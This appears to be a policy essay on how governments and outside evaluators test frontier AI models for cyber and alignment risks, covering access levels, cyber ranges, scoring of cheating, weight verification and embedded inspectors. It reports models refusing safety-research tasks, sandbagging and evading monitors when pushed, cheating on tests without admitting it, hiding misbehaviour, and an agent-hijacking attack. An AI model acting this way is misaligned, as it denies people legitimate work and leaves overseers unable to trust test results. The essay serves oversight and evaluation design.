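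CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities but at first thought that other protections made them useless to an attacker. The team then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, in which instructions planted in material an agent reads take over its behaviour. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems available to the agent during that session and impersonate the user on other websites they had logged in to.

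OpenAI credits the collaboration's "rapid feedback loops" for resolving such vulnerabilities. The company had a reason to choose a flattering example, but its technical account is specific, and the attack required expertise in both conventional cybersecurity and AI. CAISI attacked the released product, so early access had not stopped the flaws from reaching customers.

Cooperation was easy in this case because both sides wanted the flaw fixed. It endangered OpenAI's customers, and the company could repair it without withdrawing the product. There is no comparable repair when a test finds that a model is very good at cyberattacks. The developer can strengthen the safeguards, restrict who can use the model or delay the release, but each option costs it money and involves a decision that the testing agreements leave to the company.

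### What each form of access lets a tester conclude

A tester who queries the public version of a model is testing the product that customers and attackers will encounter. Getting dangerous help from the model reveals a real danger, but a refusal shows only that one attempt failed, and someone with more time or a better trick may succeed. It is therefore more useful to measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that UK AISI had found a way round the protections of every system it tested. It also reported that, over several generations of models, the time UK AISI's specialists needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests, had risen from minutes to several hours.

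When the developer removes the safeguards, the tester can measure the model's underlying capability. The result indicates what someone could do after stealing the model or defeating its protections, and therefore what the safeguards must prevent. It does not measure the risk from the public version, because a model that completes an attack without filters may be fairly safe with good ones. A government needs tests both with and without safeguards before it can judge a planned release.

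Even without safeguards, a test shows only the minimum a model can do, because a failure may mean that the testers gave it too little computing time or poor tools. In its test of Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), and the model's results were still improving as it approached that limit.

Switching off the filters does not remove any reluctance that comes from training. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed instances of sabotage. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused the research tasks, citing concerns such as the direction of the research or involvement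 in their own training. A refusal reveals little about whether the model would have sabotaged the work if it had taken part. To find out, testers may need a version that the developer has trained differently.

Testers can learn more from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, though this evidence is becoming weaker. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected. The experiment does not show that Astra does this unprompted, but it does mean that a low score with an innocent-looking chain of thought is not proof of low capability.

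A tester with the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. This can show whether a missing ability returns, which queries alone cannot reveal. UK AISI studied openly published protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 it reported that the filtering worked but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning. A tester with the weights can also examine the model's internal calculations as it answers, which may uncover knowledge missing from the answer, but those calculations are still difficult to interpret.

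Training records show whether the model has already seen the test or something like it. A student who has seen the exam paper may get full marks without understanding the subject. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the model's system card to clarify which alignment evaluations it had built after training, and how one of them related to training and to the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. An outside tester would need such information to judge whether good behaviour on those evaluations was likely to carry over to new situations.

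Developers have the most reason to refuse the deeper forms of access, because weights and training records contain most of what a company would lose if a rival or a foreign intelligence service broke into the testing laboratory. An agreement that provides only for "access to the model" therefore gives little indication of what the government will be able to conclude. NIST's announcement mentions neither weights nor training records.

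### The procedure in Executive Order 14409

The June order calls for a cyber test in addition to CAISI's wider programme. Section 3 instructs the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cyber-defence agency, CISA) to develop and maintain a classified benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing models. They must consult officials including NIST's director. The same departments set the threshold at which a model counts as a covered frontier model and share assessments with developers "as appropriate", according to the Federal Register.

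While a model is still in development, its developer can start the process by asking the government whether the model meets the designation. Before deciding, the NSA's director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government up to 30 days of access before the trusted partners get theirs. The partners' early access is meant partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

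Anthropic had already done something similar in April, when it gave its Mythos model to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences before wider release. The order would add a government review before partners receive a model. It does not specify how much time must pass between release to partners and release to the public, or what test score would prevent either release.

Keeping the benchmark secret stops developers from training a model on its questions, but it also makes it hard for a company that disagrees with its result to check or repeat the test. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a client note from the law firm Skadden by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, advises developers to assess their models' cyber abilities themselves and to consider which employees will need security clearances. Both steps would help a developer question a surprising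 designation.

Officials presumably have to test a model before they can decide whether it qualifies, but the order's confidentiality and intellectual property requirements expressly cover only the access that follows a designation. If a developer asks for an assessment and its model falls below the threshold, the developer will have shown the government an unfinished model without those express protections. The officials who designed the detailed framework may have closed this gap.

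They finished that framework by the August 1 deadline, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework provides for voluntary cybersecurity assessments, which measure frontier models' offensive capabilities before wider release. A White House official told reporters that a meeting with industry would follow on August 4, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House did not publish the document, so the order remains the best public guide to the procedure, and companies may be following different steps in practice.

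### Attacks on simulated networks

UK AISI has published much more about its results than CAISI has. By late 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart published joint pre-deployment evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. UK AISI's cyber tests are the easiest to compare over time because it has run several generations of models on the same simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges.

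One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring its network to taking it over. UK AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

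The network was an easy target in some respects because it had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The model also failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the range's ordinary office systems, so the test showed little about its ability to attack industrial machinery.

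A month later, UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a saved version from a later stage of development. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, as Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts in the institute's initial evaluation, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. UK AISI put the figure at 3 of 10 in its May post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

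Ten attempts per version are too few to establish that the newer checkpoint, with 6 successes, is better than the earlier version, with 3. If each version has a fixed chance of finishing the range and the attempts are independent, the exact 95% confidence interval for the earlier version's chance runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true chance were 7%, three or more successes in ten would happen only about 2.5% of the time. If it were 65%, three or fewer would be equally unlikely. The interval for the newer checkpoint runs from about 26% to 88%, so the two overlap widely.

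Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference, so it helps to compare the versions directly. Together they had 9 successes in 20 attempts. If the checkpoint made no difference, those successes would fall at random between two groups of ten. The newer group would then get six or more about 18% of the time, and a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60% at the usual significance level, UK AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version.

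| Range | Model | Completed attempts | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May post | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
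| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The newer checkpoint may well have been better, and it finished a range that no model had finished before. Counting completed steps would give more information from the same ten attempts than counting full completions. UK AISI has since released a tool that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops once the estimates are precise or stable enough.

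Small differences on shorter tasks are also easy to overread. The institute has a suite of 95 narrower tasks, such as finding and exploiting a single flaw. On the hardest tier, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap that The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes as within the margin of error. In its April report, UK AISI had given Mythos Preview 73% on expert-level tasks. Comparing that score with GPT-5.5's 71.4% would put Mythos Preview ahead, so scores are safe to compare only when they come from the same version of a test under the same conditions.

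In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. UK AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

In December 2026 AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, built with the American security company SpecterOps. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate Windows networks for office work, administration and research. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, automatic protection on individual machines and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The builders did not plant a route through these defences. The model started with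 a connection to the network but no login details, and had to recover a scrambled copy of the password of the research network's chief administrator (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut another GPT-6 Astra attempt short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A change from no successes to all successes is convincing even in a small sample. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

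GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price, 42 attempts would cost about $7,000. Other models and ranges may be more expensive, but cost alone does not seem a good reason to run only ten attempts when a government might base a decision on the result.

The result needs several qualifications. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, so they started closer to the target than UK AISI had intended. The developer's safeguards and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords were off, and no security team was watching. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber-defence agency, warned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He said in remarks quoted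 in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the test also provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

### Why the parties must agree on scoring beforehand

All of these figures depend on the assumption that a completed task shows the skill the testers wanted to measure. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating had tried to cheat. AISI uses "cheating" to mean taking an action outside the scope of the task, such as exploiting a weakness in the test environment instead of solving the problem, and does not imply an intention to deceive. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their chain of thought.

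Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and UK AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated.

Rates of this size can noticeably change a score. Suppose a model completes 200 of 475 tasks honestly and gets the right answer on another 67 by cheating. Counting the cheated answers as successes gives a score of 56%, counting them as failures gives 42%, and excluding those runs gives 49%. Each method is defensible, so a tester who chooses one after seeing the results can favour a conclusion without falsifying anything.

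Measures that extrapolate are much more sensitive to scoring choices. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can be, in skilled human working time, for the model to complete it half the time. METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol gave estimates ranging from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours for the same answers, depending on how METR scored cheating.

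The size of the gap follows from how the time horizon is estimated. In a simple version, a model's chance of completing a task of length t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the time horizon and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a model completes 55% of eight-hour tasks and b is 1, its horizon is about 10 hours. If counting cheated answers raises its success rate to 70%, the horizon becomes about 19 hours. But extra successes on long tasks also flatten the curve, and if b falls to 0.5, the same 70% gives a horizon of more than 43 hours. The test suite may contain few tasks near that length, so small changes in scoring can move the estimate far into a range that nobody has measured.

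The right way to score cheating depends partly on the purpose of the test. A company choosing a model to write reliable software would want to count cheating as failure. A security agency has a reason to be interested in cheating, because a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown a real ability to attack computers, though perhaps not the ability the task was meant to measure. The agency could report honest successes and cheating separately, but if the benchmark has a single threshold, the agency will eventually have to decide how to combine them.

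Under the June order, the choice of how to count cheated runs could determine whether a model becomes a covered frontier model. A developer that wants to avoid designation would benefit from counting them as failures, while an agency that wants access to the model would benefit from counting them as successes. The two sides can most easily agree on a rule before the first run, when neither knows which rule will favour it.

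## How each side checks that the other keeps the terms

A scoring rule that both sides accept is of little use if the developer releases a different model from the one it submitted. The developer, in turn, worries that the government could leak what it learns or use it for something other than safety. Cryptography and secure hardware can settle some of these doubts. Others require people on site, and in autumn 2026 two developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies.

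### Whether the released model is the tested one

A model can change between its test and its release. Anthropic let METR test an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2. According to the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, that version was better at AI research than the one customers got. That gap is fairly harmless, because the test overstated what the released model could do. But a later version can also be more capable than the one tested. UK AISI's newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished a simulated attack that the earlier version had not.

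A cryptographic hash, a short code that a program computes from a file, can show whether the weights have changed. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit code regardless of the file's size. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code.

To use a hash, the developer and the tester first agree on the format and order of the weight files, because the same weights saved differently produce a different hash. The developer computes the hash when the test begins and gives it to the tester. At release, the developer computes it again from the files on the machines that serve customers. If the hashes match, the weights are identical. The tester never needs a copy of the weights and cannot reconstruct them from the hash.

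The weakness is that the developer does both calculations. A dishonest company could keep the tested files in storage, hash them again on release day and give its customers something else. Attestation makes this harder. An attestation is a signed report from secure hardware on which software or model it is running, and a tester could obtain one as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and issues a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's signatures.
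2. When the machine starts, the chip hashes each piece of software before running it. It keeps the codes in a record that later software can add to but not erase.
3. The program that runs the model loads the weights, hashes them and adds the code to the record.
4. The tester sends a new random number. The chip signs this number together with the record, so the developer cannot pass off an old report as a new one.
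5. The tester checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the codes with those from the test.

The report can also include a public encryption key whose matching private key exists only inside that machine. A user who encrypts a request with the public key knows that no other machine can read it unless that machine's software passes it on, so someone independent has to read the software.

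Attestation still requires trust in the manufacturer and the chip. Researchers have broken several generations of secure chips, often by tampering with the hardware, and a developer has physical access to its own hardware. An attestation report also covers one machine at one moment, while a large developer serves customers from many thousands of machines.

A hash of the weights also doesn't cover the system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation), filters, or tools such as a web browser, which can greatly change how a product behaves even when the weights stay the same. As thezvi explains, Anthropic sells one underlying model as two products, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. If the two products use identical weight files, their hashes match, even though Mythos will help with some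 requests that Fable blocks.

The agreement could require the developer to report changes to its prompts and filter settings and let the tester repeat the affected tests. This would be more sensible than hashing the prompts and settings too and requiring an exact match, because a developer should change its filters as soon as someone finds a way round them, and an exact-match rule would penalise it for doing so.

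A hash of the weights can be too strict a check. Developers often compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, so that it runs faster on cheaper hardware. A weight of 0.7312 might become 0.73. The compressed model may answer almost exactly as before, but its hash will be completely different, and the tester can't tell from the hashes whether the developer rounded some numbers or trained the model for another month. Attested hardware could run the compression program on the tested weights and record the hash before and after, which would prove that the compressed model came from the tested one. The tester would still have to repeat some tests to find out whether compression had weakened the safeguards.

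Without attestation, a tester can send requests to the public service and compare the answers with those of the tested model. Suppose the developer sends a random 5% of requests to a different model and the tester recognises every substitution it encounters. Each check has a 95% chance of reaching the tested model, so the chance that 60 independent checks all miss the substitution is 0.95^60, or about 5%. In general, if the developer diverts a share p of requests and the tester recognises a share q of the substitutions, the chance that n independent checks all miss them is (1 − pq)^n.

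| Requests diverted | Substitutions recognised | Chance that 60 checks find nothing | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 5% | 59 |
| 5% | Half | 22% | 119 |
| 1% | All | 55% | 299 |
| 1% | Half | 74% | 598 |

Recognising a substitution is difficult because a model can answer the same question differently each time. A sensitive method will also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, 60 checks of an honest developer will produce at least one false alarm about 45% of the time. A developer that recognised the tester's account could send it the right model every time, so the tester would have to send requests from accounts that look like those of ordinary customers.

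NIST's May announcement mentions neither hashes nor attestation. CAISI can protect itself more simply by testing a model again after release, as it did with ChatGPT Agent. Testing the released product covers its filters and tools as well as its weights, but it happens only after customers have the product.

### Whether the model shows its full ability

A tester can have the right model and still get a misleading result, because the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. The clues can include an invented company whose staff have no history, or a security puzzle with one neat solution. Some of the text that models are trained on also describes how researchers test AI. The result can be misleading even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone, since it may only have learned that cautious behaviour earns rewards in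 situations that look like tests.

In September 2025 Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. In one experimental training run, evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) rose from 2% to 20.6%. The study also found evidence that this awareness made the models less likely to misbehave covertly. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), which introduced the work, described an early method of reducing such behaviour, but evaluation awareness makes it hard to judge how well such a method works.

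A model can appear to improve simply because it recognises more tests. Suppose it misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2% of tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, they will measure 7.9%, about a fifth lower, although its behaviour in real use has not changed.

Researchers usually check a model's chain of thought for signs that it knows it is being tested, so they miss cases where it notices the test without writing that down. This is a growing problem, given that OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did.

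More recent evidence shows that tests can miss a great deal, though a model's awareness of being tested is only one possible reason. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests had not detected, and OpenAI suspended access to the model and later built new tests from the failures. OpenAI attributed the failures to the model's persistence, which gives it more opportunities to do something unwanted, so short tests could have missed them even if the model never suspected it was being tested. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to draw conclusions beyond a test's specific settings. By November,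 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

One remedy is to study how the model behaves when it has no special reason to suspect a test. A developer's staff use its models every day, and the records of that work show how the models behave on real tasks. Apollo and OpenAI agreed in November 2026 on an assessment in which Apollo will check whether models have tried to subvert their developer during internal use. Apollo will also examine whether training rewarded subversion, whether demanding tests can provoke it, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

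Such records are only as good as the monitoring that flags suspicious behaviour in them. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. METR also warned that month that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Internal records therefore strengthen a test, but they may show no misbehaviour even when some occurred.

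An agreement should also allow the tester to reach no conclusion. In February 2026, Apollo Research looked at a version of Claude Opus 4.6 and declined to give any formal assessment, according to its *Scheming research*. A tester who has to choose between a pass and a fail will probably pass a model after an inconclusive test, because they have found nothing to justify a fail.

### Whether the government protects the model and keeps to its purpose

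A developer that keeps the weights on its own machines doesn't have to trust the government with them, and its logs record every request that testers send. This has a drawback for the government, because the logs reveal which attacks worry its agencies. The developer could even train its next model on the testers' questions.

CAISI's agreements permit testing in classified settings, where the developer has less protection. If the questions are too secret to appear in a company's logs, the government may want to run the model on its own machines, which would require the developer to send it the weights. The developer can protect them through attestation, by sending the weights encrypted and releasing the key only to a machine that proves it is running the agreed software, which has no function for copying files.

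The developer can also insist on a slow connection between the test room and the outside world. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes. Over a line limited to 10 megabits per second, a thief would need about 18.5 days to copy them, which gives security staff time to notice. Compressing the weights to four bits each would cut the time to less than five days, so the developer should set the limit with a thief in mind who would accept a slightly worse copy. A slow connection doesn't stop somebody from walking out with a disk, so the room also needs physical searches.

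Testers are attractive targets even when they hold no model weights. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its public systems. The key, a code that lets a program use a model, worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. CAISI often works with models whose safeguards the developer has reduced or removed, so a key stolen from CAISI could be far more dangerous.

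The hardest term to check is the limit on how test results may be used. An official who learns during a security test that a model is unreliable may remember that a year later when deciding whether to buy the model, and nothing in the developer's logs would show the connection. The parties can name the people allowed to see results, keep testers away from procurement decisions and let an auditor inspect the government's access records. These measures reduce the opportunities for misuse but cannot prove that none occurred. A developer would most likely learn of misuse from a leak, a whistleblower or an official decision that seemed to draw on the test results.

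### Testing without showing the questions or the weights

A secure enclave could remove some of the difficulty by letting the test go ahead while the government keeps its questions secret and the developer keeps its weights secret. The enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The two sides first agree on a short program that will run the test. The enclave then sends each of them an attestation that it is running that program and nothing else. The developer sends in its weights and the government its questions, both encrypted. Inside the enclave, the program runs the model on the questions, marks the answers, sends out the agreed result and erases everything else.

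Secure multiparty computation can do this without trusted hardware. Each side splits each of its numbers into shares that look random and gives each share to a different computer. To hide the number 7, for example, a program could give one computer 52 and another −45. Neither computer can work out the original from its own share, but together they can calculate with the hidden numbers and reveal only the final answer. The method is slow because the computers must exchange messages for every multiplication, and a large model performs a vast number of multiplications for each word it writes.

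In March 2026 CAISI signed an agreement with OpenMined to research methods of testing AI systems while the data, models or benchmarks stay confidential (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). OpenMined is a nonprofit that writes open-source software for this type of work. The project will use its PySyft software, which, according to Executive Gov, lets researchers analyse private information without seeing it or getting a copy. The researcher sends a calculation to whoever holds the information and receives the answer.

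The announcement described only plans, and no results for a frontier model appear to be public. NIST gave effects on the workforce and on productivity as examples of what the research might help measure. Those are very different from the cyber tests in which both sides have the most to hide. A test such as UK AISI's Zero Energy range would also be much harder to seal off than a list of questions, because the enclave would have to contain a whole simulated company network and run for many hours.

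Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. UK AISI learned how often models cheat by studying what they did during its tests. In a sealed test that reveals only a score, a cheated answer would look like an honest one. The developer also could not challenge a badly written question, because it would never see the question. The parties could program the enclave to report suspected cheating, or to keep an encrypted record that a neutral person could open in a dispute. Each addition would reveal a little of what the enclave is meant to protect, so the parties would need to agree on it before the test.

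### Inspectors who stay

Arms-control negotiators faced a similar problem in the 1980s and agreed to station inspectors at each other's factories. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left to confirm that none carried the banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari draw on this history to consider what inspection under a future AI treaty might look like.

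The inspectors at Votkinsk could check compliance by counting missiles. A missile has a fixed size and must leave the factory through a gate, and the permitted number of SS-20s was zero. Someone checking an AI model can count chips, machines with the approved hash or changes to the filters, which helps to show whether the released model is the tested one. But someone can copy a model out of a building over a cable and leave the original in place, and nobody can count a model's capabilities. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that the question changes from whether a substance is present to whether a capability is dangerous. A tester can count successful attacks, but the number depends on the tools, the time allowed and the scoring.

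Inspection under the treaty was also mutual, but no published term of the American testing agreements lets a developer station its own staff at CAISI to see how officials use what they learn.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to bring outside evaluators, who have no government powers, into their companies. Anthropic's first choice was the consultancy Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying for the work. But it also reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

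On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that the six-person team has company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture remain off limits. Under these terms, METR could in principle compare hashes of the tested and released weights, since a hash would reveal nothing about the architecture, but the published descriptions do not mention such a check.

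Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thought the comparison worked against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. The United States kept five times as many people at a single missile factory to answer a much simpler question.

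Even so, better access has already made a difference. For its test of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of remote access and ran five tasks. METR said the test was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds. For a separate inquiry into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR had 11 weeks, internal test scores, data on training and interviews with staff.

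METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used that evidence to check one of the company's claims. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which Anthropic had not accepted. An outsider with only remote access could hardly have challenged Anthropic about the threshold.

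METR's estimate was too uncertain, though, to show whether Anthropic had crossed the company's own threshold, the point at which AI helps it make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

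OpenAI has moved more slowly and offered less. In October it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, evaluators who rely on interviews will learn less if staff are afraid to talk.

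On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements that let four research organisations, METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, see some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). A six-person Apollo team will stay for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

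Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. The phrase has no agreed meaning, and the field lacks a common way of describing levels of access (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), but the agreements fall short of any ordinary reading of it. Mother Jones reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams and can choose which staff they speak to. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi notes that the evaluators also have no access to Slack, where colleagues exchange messages, and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

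Short visits have already proved inadequate at OpenAI. After the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers investigated on site, at first for two days and in the end for six. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

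## Who sees the results and to whom the testers answer

The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack published their findings. Government testers often cannot publish theirs, because the results may contain a developer's trade secrets, instructions for a cyberattack or an intelligence agency's methods. Information from a joint test can pass from the developer to the government, back to the developer, between agencies, between governments and to the public. Published rules cover only some of these exchanges. Since the summer of 2026, the White House Office of the National Cyber Director, led by Sean Cairncross, has helped decide how much of the rest is handled.

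### What developers hand over and what they hear back

A developer puts trade secrets at risk when it gives testers access to its model and perhaps some explanation of how the model works. It also risks exposing its commercial plans, because an official who tests several companies' models before release knows roughly when each company plans to launch and how good its product is. A competitor or an investor would pay well for that information. Confidentiality terms to protect both the trade secrets and the commercial plans belong in the framework that officials finished in August but have not published.

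Testing remains voluntary, but developers may have less choice about telling the government about security incidents. On October 9, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report those involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The article gives no legal basis for the demand and no penalty for ignoring it. If officials enforce it, they will hear about incidents involving models that a company never submitted for testing.

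Officials, in turn, share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and more detailed assessments are more useful. If officials say only that a model passed the threshold, the company can restrict access but doesn't know what to fix. If they add the type of attack and how often it succeeded, the company can look for the weakness itself. A full transcript lets the company repeat the attack and confirm that a fix works, but it may also reveal an intelligence agency's methods. CAISI told OpenAI enough about the attack on ChatGPT Agent for the company to fix the flaws and later describe them publicly. Officials could hardly share as much about a test based on a secret operation.

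Companies also had to wait to learn the rules of this exchange. Trump had told officials to design the framework with developers, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details shortly before the White House was due to brief selected companies on August 4, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The White House says it discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps at that meeting. A company that officials left out would have to decide whether to join without reading the terms.

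### The NSA's double role

Test results can be shared widely within the American government, since several agencies run the testing scheme or advise on it, and each may want the results for a different purpose. Any limits on sharing between them would be in the unpublished framework's terms on use and nondisclosure.

In an October article for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency has the expertise and the standing to catch a mistake. The Federal Register text divides authority slightly more than that. The Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security share responsibility for the threshold, and the director must consult other officials before making a determination. But being consulted doesn't give those officials a veto, and they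 and the director all work for the same president.

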